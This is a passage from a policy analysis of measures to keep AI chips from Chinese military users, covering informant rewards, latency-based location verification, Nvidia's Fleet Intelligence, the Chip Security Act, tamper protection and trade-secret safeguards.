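These checks can miss an account that looks ordinary. For example, a small trading company may have valid papers and pay on time, while the people logging in work for a military institute. Strict operators also risk losing business to those that ask fewer questions. The checks don't help if the provider is in China, as Northwestern Polytechnical's may have been, because a Chinese provider has little reason to enforce American rules against a Chinese university.

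### Rewards for informants

Employees may know things that inspections and bank records would not reveal, including the final customer's name. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would pay people who tell BIS about illegal exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill, which then went to the House, would also protect informants (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

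The US Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar programme for financial crime. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On those terms, an informant would receive at least $10 million from a $100 million fine, probably far more than a freight clerk could make by staying silent.

Such a reward depends on the government collecting a fine. A shell company may have no money, and a fugitive in China won't pay. American protections against retaliation are also hard to enforce against an employer in Malaysia, and they don't help someone inside a Chinese military institute. BIS would also need more investigators to handle more tips, or it could miss the accurate ones among the false ones.

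### How location verification works

A location check lets someone test where a chip is without visiting it:

1. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms with a matching public key that the reply came from that chip.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

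Because the number is new each time, an old recorded reply is useless. As with a rented server, the speed of light in fibre (about 200 kilometres per millisecond) limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A reply within 19 milliseconds would also rule out both, which leaves some room for indirect cables and slow network equipment. The test is harder to pass from a server in Hanoi, which would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds because the city is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.

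A chip may reply slowly only because the network is busy, and a chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, in storage or broken.

False alarms could overwhelm a small agency. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been smuggled, and that the check flags 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 990 smuggled chips and 990 that had not been smuggled. Repeating the check on another day would cut the false alarms to about ten, but only if their causes were temporary and unrelated. If a data centre has a bad connection, its chips will fail the check every time.

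The location check also doesn't identify who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a PLA front company is renting it. Because the check locates a chip only to within 1,000 kilometres, it can't distinguish an internet company in Beijing from a blacklisted university in the same city, so it can't enforce the conditions on licensed H200s. It is also no use for a Jetson in a drone, which may never connect to the internet.

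### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software helps them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it estimates location from the server's own readings and from communication delays. Martin reports that the software is free and open source and also monitors the chips' health.

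The software can expose smuggling even though no smuggler would run it, because a company that bought 5,000 chips has to account for all 5,000, so missing chips can be detected. This check would have been a useful test of Megaspeed.

Coverage is still limited. Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. The new requirement also leaves out buyers who don't call themselves cloud companies, such as the fake property firm in the Florida case.

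Nvidia also plans to appoint a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. That may help if sales staff push to release a suspicious order, although at Super Micro the pressure allegedly came from a co-founder who sat on the board.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three acceptable methods: regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and signals to a trusted landmark server. It also lets the Commerce Secretary approve others. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a later text in June that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require one of these mechanisms on exported chips.

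The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. That is small compared with the value of the trade it would regulate, but about $2 million a year would not pay for many inspectors.

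Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later supports Foster's account, at least for software tracking.

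The bill might still change little in practice. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, and that any one method is enough. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are clear from the wording. If the Commerce Department chose scheduled audits, a buyer could prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

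Congress is close to acting on chip exports. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed chip measures for the annual defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text, which includes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, whom they cite, says the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

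Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

### Can a chip resist its owner?

A fast reply proves only that the secret key is nearby, so the check works only if the chip's owner cannot extract the key.

Tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace when someone opens or alters it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. It works only if an inspector later examines the chip, which is unlikely in a Chinese military laboratory. Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to open without damaging it, and some designs erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. This protection needs no inspector, but a technician replacing a fan might accidentally trigger it and disable a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

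Recent evidence makes it seem less likely that hardware protections would keep a state out. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported extracting signing keys from the protected areas of current Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD do not design these protections to withstand someone with physical possession of the machine. The keys in Nvidia's chips may be better protected, but a state laboratory has far more money than a university team and can ruin as many chips as it can buy.

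Imperfect protection could still make smuggling less profitable. Suppose that a smuggled chip costs $60,000, that defeating its protection costs another $10,000, and that one attempt in five destroys it:

cost per working chip = ($60,000 + $10,000) ÷ 0.8 = $87,500

That is 46 per cent more, which would hurt a dealer who sells thousands. A military laboratory that wants eight chips would pay an extra $220,000, which is unlikely to stop it. These figures are illustrative and assume that the protection must be defeated separately on each chip. If one discovery defeated it on every chip of a model, the extra cost per chip would soon fall close to zero.

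### Keeping designs and know-how secret

Tamper protection and location checks do almost nothing to prevent copying, because a laboratory can study a chip without ever connecting it to a network. A finished chip doesn't reveal the manufacturing recipe, so companies can prevent more copying by protecting the files that contain it and the people who know it.

A chip design company can limit each engineer to the files needed for the job, record who opens them and check for unusual copying before an engineer leaves the company. Foundries can divide a process among teams so that few people know all of it. These limits slow down honest engineers, who often need to see a colleague's work to solve a problem.

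Monitoring systems can also miss someone who steals slowly. Linwei Ding copied an average of only about three files a day at Google, which would hardly stand out in an engineer's normal work. TSMC had more success in 2025, when routine monitoring led it to suspect that staff had taken secrets about its 2-nanometre process, and Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people. But monitoring can't stop engineers from using what they remember elsewhere, and the former ASML staff in Shenzhen may be more valuable to China than any file.

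Foundries also have to avoid making chips for disguised customers. TSMC made chips for one such customer, Huawei. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not a controlled AI chip. That makes TSMC less likely to do so again, but the rule does little to constrain SMIC.

### The back-door dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips, made two months earlier in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers.

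A location check can confirm a chip's identity and rough location without a back door for reading the owner's data or switching anything off. Customers can also inspect Fleet Intelligence's published code, but the code doesn't show what the chip's circuits can do, so inspecting it can't settle China's accusation.

Privacy is a related concern for customers elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location signals do not allow government surveillance. This is reasonable for a signal that carries little more than an identity and a time. But software that also reports on a server's condition could reveal how busy a company is, so it matters who can see the readings and how long they keep them.

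### Sales, Chinese rivals and older chips

Some industry groups fear that tracking would drive away foreign customers. Companies backing the bill disputed this in a June letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that BIS could approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia if it could see that the chips stayed there. Rudometkin similarly told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The argument works only if BIS does approve more sales, and so far it has added licence requirements instead.

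Tracking might also strengthen Beijing's case for Chinese chips. The effect inside China is probably small, because the government was already discouraging purchases of Nvidia's products. Buyers in other countries could turn to Huawei, but not in large numbers while Huawei can't meet demand in China. That could change within a few years.

The hardest objection to answer is that so many chips are already in China. Smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands, and Chinese companies bought many others legally. Location software can run on existing hardware, but only with the owner's cooperation. These chips will matter less for training the best models as newer chips appear, but they could be good enough for years for a laboratory that needs eight A100s to run simulations or train an image detector.

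None of the measures stops a military from downloading a published AI model. The table shows how each measure can affect the three routes to a military user.

| Measure | Diversion | Copying | Civilian economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Find missing or fake servers | No effect | Can check a data centre's customer records |
| Reseller checks and licences | Block known fronts and large suspicious orders | Little effect, since a few samples are enough | Set conditions on data centres abroad |
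| Customer checks by cloud firms | No effect | No effect | Block known military renters but miss good fronts |
| Rewards for informants | Can reveal the hidden buyer | Can reveal illegal technology transfers | Can expose a renter's real identity |
| Location verification | Flags chips that move or stop answering | No effect | Does not identify the user |
| Tamper protection | Makes location checks harder to defeat | Makes a chip somewhat harder to study | No effect |
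| Protection of trade secrets | No effect | Hinders theft of files but not study of samples | No effect |
| Foundry checks | No effect | Keep foreign foundries from making a copy | Limit the supply of AI chips to Chinese firms |
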